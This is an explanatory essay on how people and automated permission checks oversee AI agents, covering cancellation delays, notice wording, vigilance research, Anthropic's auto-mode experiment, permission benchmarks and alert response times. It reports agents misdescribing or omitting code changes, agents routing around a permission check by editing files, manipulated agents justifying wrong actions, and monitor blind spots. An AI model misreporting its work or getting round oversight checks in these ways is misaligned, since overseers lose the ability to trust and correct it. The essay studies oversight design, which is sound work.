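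People also tend to see more than language models do before they step in. In *AI Assistants Overassist*, Teo, Jain and colleagues (2026) showed participants a student's reasoning about a brain teaser, 50 characters at a time, and let them interrupt once with advice. The student was a language model. The people who interrupted did so 74% of the way through the reasoning on average, compared with 24% for language models in the same role.

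Waiting helped people avoid unnecessary interruptions. On the puzzles that the student would have solved alone, people interrupted 37% of the time and the models 72%. Tutors have good reason to hold back, since students learn by struggling, so a supervisor protecting a customer list might well step in earlier. But if she also waits to see where things are going, the countdown will end and the agent will act before she is sure.

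A delay based on response times to clear-cut cases will be too short for unclear ones. If a company tests its supervisors with an agent that announces it will delete the payroll, it learns how fast they can cancel an obviously wrong action, but not how long they would take to judge a plausible email to a plausible address.

Where the company puts the delay also matters. The manager can judge an email to a named person by itself. But if the agent has spent an hour reorganising the shared folders based on a mistaken idea of what the company wanted, each move may still look reasonable, and she is unlikely to notice the mistake during a few seconds' delay before each one. She would do better with a summary of the whole job and a way to stop it before a step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting the old folders.

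### What to put in the announcement

A good notice can shorten this stage because the supervisor doesn't have to look for the facts she needs. Many people won't read much of it, so the fact that would make somebody cancel should come first. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 34% said they skim, 32% check which file the request names, and 25% focus on the command or title. These answers are self-reported, so the share who read carefully is probably lower.

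Suppose the agent has confused Jo March, a colleague, with Jo Marsh, the contractor. It might describe its own action like this:

> I'm sending Jo the customer list she asked for this morning.

That takes less than 3 seconds to read, and the manager will almost certainly let it through. Now suppose that ordinary program code builds the notice from the email itself:

> Email customer-list.xlsx (2,140 customers) to Jo Marsh, Marsh Design. Outside the company. No earlier emails to this address. Cannot be recalled.

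This one takes about 5 seconds, but it saves her from searching her own mail. It contains the exact file and recipient, the number of customers affected, and a warning that nobody can undo the action. The line about earlier emails is the most likely to reveal the mistake.

Holloran (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Approvals*, gives programmers similar advice. The screen should show the action's real *arguments*, which are the values the agent has filled in, such as an order number or an amount. The program should also work out the action's effect itself rather than rely on the model's description. A reviewer would spot the mistake in "Refund $940.00 of $94.00" in a second, but a sentence about processing the customer's refund would hide it.

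For a command like `npm run analyze`, the notice would have to include the script that will run and any changes to it since it last ran. That makes the notice longer, so the delay has to be longer too. Highlighting the changed line would save some of that time.

An agent's summary can mislead in two ways. The agent may be mistaken, in which case its summary repeats the mistake. The agent that confused the two Jos would say in good faith that the email was going to the right one. Or somebody may have manipulated the agent. Holloran points out that if an attacker has slipped it instructions through a web page or a support ticket, the agent will give a convincing explanation for the wrong action.

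*Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 sets of code changes with the agents' descriptions of them and found a serious mismatch in 1.7%. The rate ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% depending on the agent. The true share may be somewhat higher, because the automated score missed nearly half of the mismatches in a sample that the researchers checked by hand.

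Of 432 full or partial mismatches, the most common type (45.4%) was a description of changes that the agent hadn't made. That is a nuisance, but it wouldn't lead a supervisor to overlook a harmful change. Another 22% left out significant changes, so a supervisor relying on those descriptions could miss a harmful one.

*How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that agents' descriptions generally fit the code. Newer agents may well write better descriptions. But a low average error rate is only partly reassuring, because an agent that has misunderstood its task is more likely than usual both to take a harmful action and to misdescribe it.

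The agent's explanation is still useful because program code can't always be used to determine why the agent is taking an action. The manager also needs to know whether a colleague asked for the list that morning. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% were less likely to grant a request that didn't fit the task they had given the agent, so people do compare the request with the task when they can. A notice can help by showing the colleague's original message next to the action. If Jo March asked for the list and the email is going to Jo Marsh, the manager can see the difference without relying on the agent's explanation.

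## Why people who are watching still miss bad actions

Even the better notice about Jo Marsh works only if the manager reads it. If the agent has already announced 60 harmless actions that day, she may well only glance at the 61st. Psychologists have studied failures like this since the Second World War and have found several causes, which need different remedies.

### Mackworth's clock

In 1943 the Royal Air Force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. The operators were well trained and had good reason to pay attention, but they missed more submarines the longer they watched.

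Shalev describes Mackworth's laboratory version of the job in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. A six-inch pointer moved around a plain white face, one step a second. It skipped a step twelve times in 20 minutes, or about once every 100 steps, and the person watching had to report each skip.

People detect fewer rare events as a period of monitoring goes on, an effect called the *vigilance decrement*. In a two-hour session, detection dropped after the first half hour and stayed low for the rest. The National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports a loss of about 10% after 30 minutes, followed by a slower decline. In later experiments, the drop was usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

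A half-hour break restored performance completely. A telephone call after an hour, urging the person to try harder, did the same for a while. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, counts the call as an interruption because simply urging people to be attentive had no effect.

Someone employed to watch an agent's actions all afternoon is in much the same position as Mackworth's volunteers. The office manager isn't, because she does other work between notices. She is more exposed to the effects of rarity and repetition, which can occur without a long watch.

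### What gets worse

Klein and Feltmate describe a meta-analysis by See and colleagues (1995) that combined 42 studies with 138 experimental conditions. Across conditions, sensitivity (measures such as d′) fell between the start and the end of the watch by an average of 0.71 times the ordinary variation in the scores, which is a fairly large drop.

The largest average drop, 0.91, came from slow-paced tasks in which people looked for a physical difference between things they could see or hear together, but only seven conditions were of that kind. Pace mattered most when people had to compare a light or sound with one they remembered. The predicted drop in those tasks went from almost nothing at the slowest rates to about 1.0 at the fastest. Checking an agent's actions is closest to judging symbols against a remembered standard, such as a company rule. Tasks of that kind had an average drop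 of about 0.77, but from only eight conditions.

Researchers disagree about whether sensitivity (d′) really falls. People may instead become more reluctant to report anything, which lowers both their correct detections and their false alarms. Many experiments have so few false alarms to begin with that the number can't fall much further, which makes growing reluctance look like a loss of sensitivity.

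Thomson and colleagues tested this by asking people to watch for words naming four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional lures, words naming animals without four legs. When the researchers compared only targets and lures, sensitivity (d′) held steady, but people became more reluctant to respond. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*. Other recent analyses point to lapses, in which the person stops responding to anything for a while.

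An office supervisor who has grown reluctant to object to an agent's actions might cancel more of the bad ones if her employer tells her that needless cancellations are fine, but this won't help if she has stopped checking them.

People also get slower at noticing changes the longer they watch. In the 1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration had 52 people monitor a simulated air traffic display for two hours, with ten changes to detect every half hour. Their detection times rose significantly over the session. A delay based on how quickly supervisors respond when they are fresh will therefore be too short for the end of a shift.

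### Exhausted or bored

There are two main explanations for the vigilance decrement, and they are nearly opposite. One is that watching uses up mental resources faster than people can restore them. Grier (2003) notes that people who do it report a heavy mental workload, although psychologists used to regard it as dull but undemanding. Detection also falls more steeply when the task is harder or the person is short of sleep, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025).

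The other explanation is that supervisors have too little to do, so their attention drifts to something more interesting. In support of this, people report more stray thoughts as a watch goes on, and they sometimes do better when the task is more varied or they have a second one. In one experiment, performance fell with both a low and a high workload but didn't fall with a moderate one, though other researchers haven't always been able to repeat this result. Both explanations are probably right some of the time. A company can address both by having supervisors alternate between watching and other work, which shortens each watch for those who are tired and gives bored ones more to do.

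Peter Hancock, a critic of this research, argues that laboratory experiments largely create the decrement by imposing a pointless watch on people who have nothing at stake. Some workplace evidence supports him. In a study of people examining mammograms, sensitivity didn't decline over time. But Hemmerich and colleagues cite declines in realistic studies of automated driving and in surveillance and military monitoring, and the research began because real radar operators were missing signals.

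People can miss many signals even when their performance doesn't decline over time. In some experiments, volunteers watched between 6 and 36 sources at once for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, but they missed many signals throughout.

### The rarer the target, the more people miss

Rare targets are hard to catch even in the first few minutes. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had people search for a tool in cluttered images, rather like airport X-rays. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. One cause of this *low-prevalence effect* is that people who rarely find anything give up each search sooner.

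Another is that they need more convincing. The bell-curve model of judgement shows how strong this effect can be. Let p be the share of actions that are harmful, and suppose the supervisor tries to make as few mistakes as possible, counting a missed harmful action and a needless cancellation as equally bad. She should then cancel when her impression of danger is more than

d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p)/d′

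standard deviations above the centre of the harmless curve. As harmful actions become rarer, the second term grows and she needs a stronger impression before she cancels. With a d′ of 2, the results are as follows.

| Share of actions that are harmful | Harmful actions she cancels | Harmless actions she cancels |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 46% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

She is equally good at telling harmful actions from harmless ones in every row. When 1% of actions are harmful, she lets nine out of ten of them through because objecting more often would mean cancelling many harmless ones. If she counts a miss as 99 times as bad as a needless cancellation, she again catches 84% of the harmful actions. But she would then also cancel about 157 of the 990 harmless actions in every 1,000, and her colleagues would soon complain.

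People don't follow the formula exactly, but they move in the same direction. Klein and Feltmate describe a 1969 experiment in which Baddeley and Colquhoun varied the share of targets from 2% to 36%. Both correct detections and false alarms rose with the share. People also tended to report fewer targets as the session went on.

The effects of early experience also seem to last. The National Academies' chapter cites several studies in which people who had trained with frequent signals did better later, even when the signals became rare. A company could therefore start new supervisors on practice sessions with many bad actions.

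### Repetition and trust

*Habituation* is paying less attention to a prompt or alert because it is repeated and usually harmless. It depends on how many similar notices a person has seen, whether over an hour or a month. *Complacency* is checking less because the system has a good record. It can affect someone who sees very few notices, if the agent has always been reliable.

A manager who comes back rested from a two-week holiday has no vigilance decrement, but she can still miss a harmful action because the notices look like the hundreds she has already ignored, the agent has a good record, and harmful actions are as rare as before.

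People sometimes choose to check less. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), an interview study, some participants decided how closely to check an AI's work based on the stakes, the time they had and their confidence in the system. That is sensible if they judge the stakes correctly. Others had stopped checking without noticing at the time, and some kept approving actions while caring only about whether the final result worked.

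### One dangerous command

The most direct evidence about AI agents comes from a large experiment reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, traditionally stopped for approval before running many commands. The experiment compared people's answers to those prompts with the decisions of an AI model that reviews each action and blocks those it judges too dangerous.

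Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor to work on a coding task in a specially built environment. The testers knew someone was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was different, so approving it did no harm.

Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) refused the command. The automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Anthropic also reports that the check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people refused only 6 that the check allowed. The other figures in this table were calculated by subtraction.

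| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Check allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Using both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the check alone. If the testers' misses were unrelated to the check's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the check allowed. They caught 6, which suggests that the commands the check missed were also harder for people to catch. A company that puts a supervisor behind an automatic filter may therefore underestimate how many bad commands get past both if it multiplies their miss rates.

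Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop could equally be a vigilance decrement (attention fading over time) or habituation to repeated prompts, because time spent and the number of prompts rose together. The testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest.

The low detection rate at the start matters more than the later decline. Even early on, people missed about 83% of the dangerous commands, so regular breaks would at best have brought them back to catching one in six. The rarity of these commands is a likely reason, since each tester saw only one in a whole session. In the command-approval game, where threats were common, players caught about two thirds of them.

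Anthropic also reports that its real users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting a job. Anthropic takes the approval rate as a sign that many people click through by reflex. On its own, the rate is weak evidence of this, because if 97% of the commands are fine, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) gives an earlier rate of about 93%, and the rise could mean either less careful users or better agents.

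The rejected plans show that the same users do object when they have something worth reading. But people reject plans for many reasons besides danger, such as wanting a different design. A plan also arrives once, at a natural stopping point, and concerns the user's goal. That supports the earlier suggestion to give the office manager one summary of a whole reorganisation rather than a notice for every folder.

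### How far the experiment applies

The testers weren't working on their own code. A programmer whose own files are at risk has more reason to read a command and is more likely to know that it doesn't belong, so catch rates at work could be well above 13.6%. They could also be lower, since a dangerous command may turn up once in several months rather than once a session, and nobody at work expects to be evaluated. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting the automated check as the new standard setting.

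The experiment also used approval prompts, not timed cancellation windows. Testers had to click to continue, and approving was the quickest way. A supervisor with a cancellation window may avoid the habit of clicking "yes", but she can also ignore the notice completely, which testers could not do. The experiment does not show which difference matters more.

The testers' result does apply to the length of a delay, because they had no time limit and 86.4% of them still approved the command. Most of them needed a reason to look harder rather than more time. Similarly, according to the National Academies' chapter, experiments on simpler signals show that people detect one more often if it stays visible for longer, but the benefit levels off at about four seconds.

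Anthropic also examined sessions of real work that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. The comparison is only suggestive, because users had chosen their own settings and the flagged sessions weren't a random sample. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, written the day after the announcement, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant approvals don't keep people safe. But he pointed out that the check had let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attacks.

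### What the automated check misses

The 89% applies to clearly dangerous commands. Actions that would be fine in one place and harmful in another are a harder test. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a set of 128 such tasks in which the user's aim is clear but the request doesn't specify exactly what the agent may act on. For example, a user may ask the agent to delete old experiment files without saying that some of them belong to a colleague.

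The check missed 81% of the actions that went too far. More than a third of all actions never reached it, because it didn't examine edits to files inside the project, and the agent could often edit a file to get the same result as an action the check would have examined. Among the actions it did examine, it missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of those that were permitted.

Ji and colleagues published those results in April 2026, so they tested auto mode before Anthropic strengthened it and made it the default in August, though their abstract gives no version number. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, ran the same tasks on version 2.1.311. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), auto mode had already become the default on every plan in version 2.1.283. The check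 still missed 13 of the 24 actions that went too far (54%) and blocked 19 of 52 permitted ones (37%). Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, missed 93% of the actions that went too far, and Alibaba's Qwen Code missed 80%.

The samples are small, and each check evaluated its own agent's actions, so the ranking of the three products means little. The checks missed bad actions because they had no information showing that the files involved were off limits. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 actions that went too far broke a rule that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read.

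Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent could touch, such as only files belonging to a named user. They reran Claude Code's check on the same actions, and its miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, while the share of permitted actions it wrongly blocked fell from 42% to 2%. (The starting miss rate is 67% here rather than 54% because the check's answers can vary between runs.) When the three agents repeated the whole tasks with the added sentence in the request, none proposed an action that went beyond what was allowed.

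Writing the rule down was therefore more effective than any delay could have been. The office manager could tell the agent to send customer lists only to people inside the company. The best reason to ask a supervisor is that she may know a rule nobody has written down. She knows that Jo Marsh is a contractor, even if the agent and its check don't have that information.

### Replace the supervisor or change her job?

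Anthropic addresses this problem by letting the check decide on ordinary actions, but it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the check blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the supervisor's job is badly designed. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who mostly approve a machine's work lose the attention and skill they need to catch its mistakes. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. Operators get less practice as the machine improves, but they still have to take over when something unusual goes wrong.

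They also describe a feedback loop. If developers train an agent on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim. The loop is plausible, but they did not measure it.

Their remedies include:

- asking the supervisor to record her own view before she sees the agent's
- grouping related actions so that she can review them together
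- having software check whatever doesn't need human judgement
- rotating people between tasks and enforcing breaks
- making sure that the person who approves an action doesn't gain from it

They also suggest *canaries*, which are known errors that the company plants in the agent's work to see whether the supervisor catches them. Anthropic's swapped command was in effect a canary. For an enforced delay, the system could announce a harmful action that it will never carry out. This measures the catch rate directly, and it also means people see bad actions more often, which should make them more willing to cancel. However, estimating a catch rate of around 50% to within 10 percentage points takes nearly 100 canaries, or about two years at one a week.

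Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks for permission to act in the middle of a plan that the user also has to follow. The difference is real, but it doesn't show that people can't adapt, and much of the evidence for lasting harm is early, including people's own reports and a study of brain activity during essay writing. They also argue that better explanations won't solve the problem because tired people don't read them closely, which fits Anthropic's result well.

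Mitchell and colleagues' position paper argues for the remedies without testing them on people who supervise agents. Anthropic has stronger evidence on clearly dangerous commands, where the automated check did far better than people. Mitchell and colleagues have the better case for keeping a person involved when an action's harm depends on something only the company knows, because the check does badly on those actions. The two approaches overlap, since Mitchell and colleagues include automated checks among their remedies and Anthropic keeps people involved when the stakes are highest.

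### Choosing which actions to hold

A company can use an automated check to choose which actions to delay, so that the supervisor sees fewer harmless ones. If a check picks out 100 of the 1,000 actions in the earlier example, including 9 of the 10 harmful ones, then 9% of the actions she sees are harmful, up from 1%. In the bell-curve model, a supervisor who minimises her mistakes then catches about four harmful actions, compared with one if she reviews all 1,000. If she is cautious enough to catch 84% of the harmful actions she sees, she cancels about 14 harmless ones rather than 157.

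This assumes that she can still tell harmful actions from harmless ones equally well, but she probably can't, because the check leaves her the harder cases. If her d′ is 1.5 instead of 2 and she minimises her mistakes, she catches about two harmful actions, which is still better than one. The company should also consider blocking all 100. That would stop nine harmful actions along with 91 harmless ones, which is worthwhile if the agent can easily ask again, but not if each block wastes an afternoon's work.

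Each extra notice also makes the others less effective. In vigilance experiments, people are slower and less accurate when harmless events come more often, even if the share of targets stays the same. The National Academies' chapter calls the frequency of these events probably the most powerful influence on performance of any display feature.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) applies the same reasoning to agents. It compares a reviewer who gets five requests with one who gets hundreds, and concludes that asking about more actions can be less safe, because the reviewer tires and starts approving everything. The result comes from a model, not human reviewers, so a company can't use it to work out how many requests are too many.

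*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that people make decisions at set points, chosen by how risky, sensitive and reversible each action is. It also suggests relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This means fewer notices, but any remaining harmful actions will be rarer and the supervisor will trust the agent more, so the company should keep planting canaries.

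The office manager could sensibly start by letting replies to existing contacts go out without a notice and delaying only emails that send customer data to a new address. If that cuts the notices from 60 a day to three a week, the company can reasonably make each delay several minutes long, and she has a much better reason to read each notice.

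## How long it takes to get a busy person's attention

The office manager now has good reason to read each of her three notices a week, but she may be in a meeting when one arrives. The drivers in the takeover experiments were already behind the wheel when the car signaled them to take over. A supervisor who is on duty but busy with something else can take several minutes just to see a notice.

### Seen, acknowledged and started

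Suppose that at 2:00 the agent announces it is about to send an email. The notice reaches the manager's phone five seconds later, and the phone buzzes in her bag. At 2:06 she takes it out and sees the notice. At 2:07 she taps "acknowledge" on her way out of the meeting, and at 2:12 she is at her desk with the email open.

Her *acknowledgement time*, which runs from when an alert is sent until the person signals that they have seen it, is 7 minutes. With a 10-minute cancellation window, the company's records would show that she answered three minutes before the window closed, even though the email went out two minutes before she could read it.

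Published response times often stop at the acknowledgement because alerting software records that tap automatically. The tap mostly just stops the software from calling somebody else, and it is a poor guide to when the person will start work. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, for companies running agents, recommends logging when the system notified a reviewer and when the reviewer responded. If the company also logged when the reviewer opened the details, it could tell whether she was slow to notice the request or slow to decide.

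Researchers also stop timing at different points. Some studies of phones measure the time until the person opens the list of notifications, and others the time until the person opens the app. Studies of nurses measure the time until the nurse reaches the patient. These figures therefore need some care before anyone uses them to set a delay.

### Phone notifications

The largest study, *Large-scale assessment of mobile notifications* (Shirazi, Henze and colleagues, 2014), also reports the shortest time. It collected nearly 200 million notifications from more than 40,000 people, and half of the clicks came within 30 seconds. *Dismissed! A Detailed Exploration of How Mobile Phone Users Handle Push Notifications* (Pielot, Vradi and Park, 2018) points out that this figure leaves out every notification that people dismissed.

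People leave most notifications from some kinds of app unopened. Pielot, Vradi and Park recorded 794,525 notifications on the phones of 278 people in Spain, over about four weeks per person. People opened the app for 64% of personal messages, but for only 15% of emails and 16% of notifications from apps such as file storage and security tools. When they did open a notification, they took about the same time for every kind. The kinds differed mainly in how soon people saw them and how soon they removed the ones they didn't open.

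Notices from an agent's own app would probably be treated like those from storage and security tools. People dealt with those quickly, and within two minutes they had attended to about the same share of them as of personal messages. But most of the notifications disappeared without anyone opening the app. (Some notifications expire by themselves, and some people respond on another device.) If people opened 16% of an agent's notices, and the median time to open those was 30 seconds, they would open only 8% of all notices within 30 seconds. This estimate is crude because it combines two studies, and a supervisor with a duty to respond should do much better than someone dismissing an antivirus reminder.

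Two smaller studies measured how long people took to look at a notification, whether or not they acted on it. *An In-Situ Study of Mobile Phone Notifications* (Pielot, Church and de Oliveira, 2014) followed 15 people for a week. The median time until they opened the list of notifications or the app was 6.6 minutes for weekday messages, 3.5 minutes for weekend messages and 27.7 minutes for weekend emails. The email figure is probably too high, since people may have already read the email on a computer.

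In *Didn't You See My Message?*, Pielot, de Oliveira and colleagues (2014) recorded 6,423 messages to 24 people over two weeks. The volunteers took a median of 6.15 minutes to look at a message, and they looked at a quarter of the messages in less than a minute. If the office manager is like them, with a one-minute window she would see three out of four notices too late to cancel the action.

An audible alert may help less than one would expect. In the 15-person study, people saw notifications soonest when the phone was set to vibrate, and there was no evidence that they were slower with a silent phone than with one that made a sound. However, only 12% of the notifications arrived in silent mode, and people who silence their phones may check them more often. *Investigating Mobile Users’ Ringer Mode Usage and Attentiveness and Responsiveness to Communication* reports that people were less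 likely to attend to a notification immediately if nothing signalled its arrival. Both results could be right if a sound brings some people to the phone at once and the rest look when they would have anyway. An agent that gives people only a short time to cancel should still make a sound, because it relies on those who respond at once.

In *I'll be there for you*, Dingler and Pielot (2015) studied more than 55,000 messages to 42 people, who were attentive to their phones for 12.1 hours a day. When their attention lapsed, it returned within 5 minutes in 75% of cases. That figure overstates how often a five-minute window would reach an inattentive person.

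But a notice is more likely to arrive during a long lapse than a short one. Suppose the manager has four lapses in a day, three lasting 2 minutes each and one lasting 54. Three quarters of them end within 5 minutes, as in the study. But the long lapse accounts for 54 of the 60 minutes in total, so a notice that arrives at a random moment during a lapse has a 90% chance of arriving during the long one. If it does, she will probably take much longer than 5 minutes to look at it.

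### Hospital alarms

Nurses are a better comparison in one way, because responding to alarms is part of their job and a patient's life may depend on it. For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours. When a potentially critical alarm went off with no nurse or doctor in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to come in or look through the window or door.

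Nurses took a median of 3.3 minutes to answer an alarm in intensive care, where each nurse usually had one or two patients. On the general ward, where each had two to four, the median was 9.8 minutes, and a quarter of the alarms went unanswered for more than 22 minutes.

The ward nurses had reasons to be slow. Only 1% of the ward's alarms about a patient's condition called for any action. Most alarms also sent a text to the nurse's phone, but it gave only the room number and the word "monitor", so the nurse couldn't judge the urgency from it. The notice about Jo Marsh and the customer list is far clearer, since the manager can tell from her phone that it is worth leaving a meeting for.

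Bonafide and colleagues also sorted the alarms by how many needless ones the same patient's equipment had produced in the previous two hours. These are the results for the ward, in minutes.

| Needless alarms in the previous two hours | 50% answered | 75% answered | 90% answered | 95% answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 29 | 9.8 | 17.8 | 25.0 | 28.9 |
| 30 to 79 | 11.6 | 22.4 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| 80 or more | 8.3 | 57.6 | 63.8 | 69.5 |

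After 80 or more needless alarms, the median response time was lower than in the other two groups, but a quarter of the alarms were still unanswered after almost an hour. A hospital that tracked only the median would have missed these delays. The last row comes from just 58 alarms, so the exact figures are uncertain. In intensive care, the median rose from 1.6 minutes in the group with the fewest needless alarms to 16 minutes in the group with the most.

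Habituation could explain this pattern, but so could workload, since a nurse with a very sick patient may be too busy to respond quickly. The sample was too small to separate the two. The true delays may be longer than those in the table. The nurses knew about the cameras, and four of the 36 said they had responded faster because of them. The researchers also had to leave out 108 alarms that were still unanswered when filming stopped.

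The team's next study casts some doubt on habituation as the explanation. According to Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017), the number of earlier needless alarms made no difference to response times in that study, but nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes, compared with 10.4 minutes for other alarms. They could evidently get to a room in about a minute when they thought it mattered, so most of the usual delay came from priorities rather than walking distance. A company could therefore give its most serious notices their own sound, as long as it uses that sound rarely.

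*The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms* (Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues, 2017) reports a median response time of 55 seconds for critical alarms in a Dutch intensive care unit for newborns. This figure has the same flaw as the 30 seconds for phones, because it includes only the alarms for which a nurse entered the room within 90 seconds. When an alarm went off with no nurse in the room, a nurse entered within that time in 26% of cases, so the median for all of those alarms must be more than 90 seconds.

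The other 74% weren't all oversights. In a questionnaire, the nurses said they look at their handheld device immediately and then use what they know about the baby to decide whether to go. The most common alarm, for low oxygen, typically lasted 10 seconds, so many stopped before anyone could have arrived. Nurses were more likely to come the longer an alarm lasted.

Waiting to see whether an alarm stops can be reasonable when most alarms stop harmlessly. It is a bad habit during a cancellation window, because if the supervisor waits, the notice disappears when the agent sends the email.

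### Engineers on call

Companies that run large websites keep engineers *on call*, which means the engineers must respond to any alert (a *page*) they receive during their shift. Google's *Being On-Call* gives typical response limits of 5 minutes for services that users depend on directly and 30 minutes for less urgent systems. These limits are targets each team agrees on in advance, so they don't show how quickly engineers actually respond.

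The targets follow from how much downtime the company will accept. If a service must work 99.99% of the time, it can be down for only about 13 minutes in three months. An engineer who takes 15 minutes to respond to one failure has already exceeded that limit. A company could set a target for its agent's supervisor in the same way, based on how long the agent's work can wait.

A target of this kind limits what a person can do during the day. Google's *On-Call* explains that an engineer with a 5-minute target must always be within arm's reach of a charged laptop that is logged in and connected to the network. They can't travel, and they have to coordinate closely with a backup. With a 30-minute target, they can run a quick errand. The office manager can't meet a 5-minute target on a day of meetings, even if company policy requires it.

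In a Google podcast, an engineer named Vrai described an even tighter limit. The team looked after the network that connects Google's internal systems to the internet, and had three minutes from a page to be at a computer fixing the problem. They had just moved into a building with terrible phone reception and Wi-Fi, which made it hard to receive a page in the bathroom. The target was right to count the time until an engineer was working on the problem, rather than stopping when someone acknowledged the page.

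Google's engineers can respond within five minutes partly because Google keeps their workload low. It allows at most two incidents in a 12-hour shift, because each takes about six hours to deal with, including the follow-up work. On a typical day it expects none. Evernote, which *On-Call* also describes, pages its engineers only for problems that need immediate action and sends an email about those that can wait until the next business day.

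### Passing the alert to somebody else

If the first person doesn't answer, the system can *escalate*, or pass the alert to another person. Some teams at Google have a second engineer on call to catch the pages that the first one misses, and AWS advises companies that use agents to name secondary reviewers.

Suppose the agent's notice goes to the office manager first. If she hasn't answered after 5 minutes, it goes to the bookkeeper, and after another 5 minutes to the owner. Each of them answers within 5 minutes with probability 0.7, regardless of what the others do. The chance that all three fail to answer is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, so the chance that at least one does is 97.3%. In general, with n people who each answer with probability p, it is

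1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| People tried | Time allowed | Chance that somebody answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 70% |
| 2 | 10 minutes | 91% |
| 3 | 15 minutes | 97.3% |

This slightly understates the chances, because the manager might still answer in the tenth minute, after the notice has moved on to the bookkeeper. But 0.7 is generous for people with ordinary phones and no formal duty to respond. The median of 6.15 minutes for messages means that people looked at fewer than half of them within 5 minutes. If p is 0.45, the chance that at least one of three people answers in time is 83% instead of 97%.

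The window also has to be longer than 15 minutes. If the owner picks up the phone in the fifteenth minute, he still has to read the notice, decide and cancel. Allowing two minutes for that makes the window 17 minutes.

A very short window leaves no time to consult anyone. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that a Patriot missile operator has about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision. They consider this too short to sort out false targets or to check by other means of communication whether an aircraft is friendly.

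The company could instead alert all three people at once. On the same assumptions, this gives a 97.3% chance of an answer within 5 minutes rather than 15. But it interrupts three people each time, and each may assume that one of the others is dealing with the alert, which would lower p. This makes most sense for rare and serious actions, with a message to everyone as soon as somebody has taken charge.

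A third option is to start with whoever is most likely to answer. Chat apps show when a person was last online, but in a study of 24 people by Pielot and colleagues, that time was a weak predictor of whether somebody would look at a message sooner than the median of about six minutes. It was right 58.8% of the time, when guessing would be right 50% of the time. A model that used other signals, such as how recently the screen had come on and the hour of the day, was right 70.6% of the time, and 81% of the time when it predicted a fast look. The researchers trained and tested the model on the same people, so it might do worse with a new employee. Still, using such a model to choose the first person could raise the catch rate more than adding a few minutes to the window.

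### When everyone is out for the same reason

The 97.3% figure is right only if the three people miss notices independently. In a small company, they will often miss the same notice for the same reason. The most obvious reason is that it arrives at night or on a weekend, but all three might also be at the same staff meeting, or the chat service might be down.

Suppose that nobody can answer 10% of the notices because of something that affects all three people. Each of them still answers 70% of notices overall, so each must answer about 78% of the others (0.7 ÷ 0.9). The chance that nobody answers is then

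0.1 + 0.9 × (1 − 0.778)³ ≈ 0.11

Only 89% of notices now get an answer, so 110 out of 1,000 go unanswered instead of 27, even though each person is as reliable as before. A fourth person would raise the 89% to just under 90%, and adding more people could not raise it above 90%.

The company can check its own records for this problem. If people miss notices independently, the bookkeeper should miss about 30% of notices whether or not the manager missed them. In the example with a shared cause, he misses 48% of those the manager missed. A noticeably higher miss rate for the second person when the first has missed a notice suggests that the two are often unavailable at the same time.

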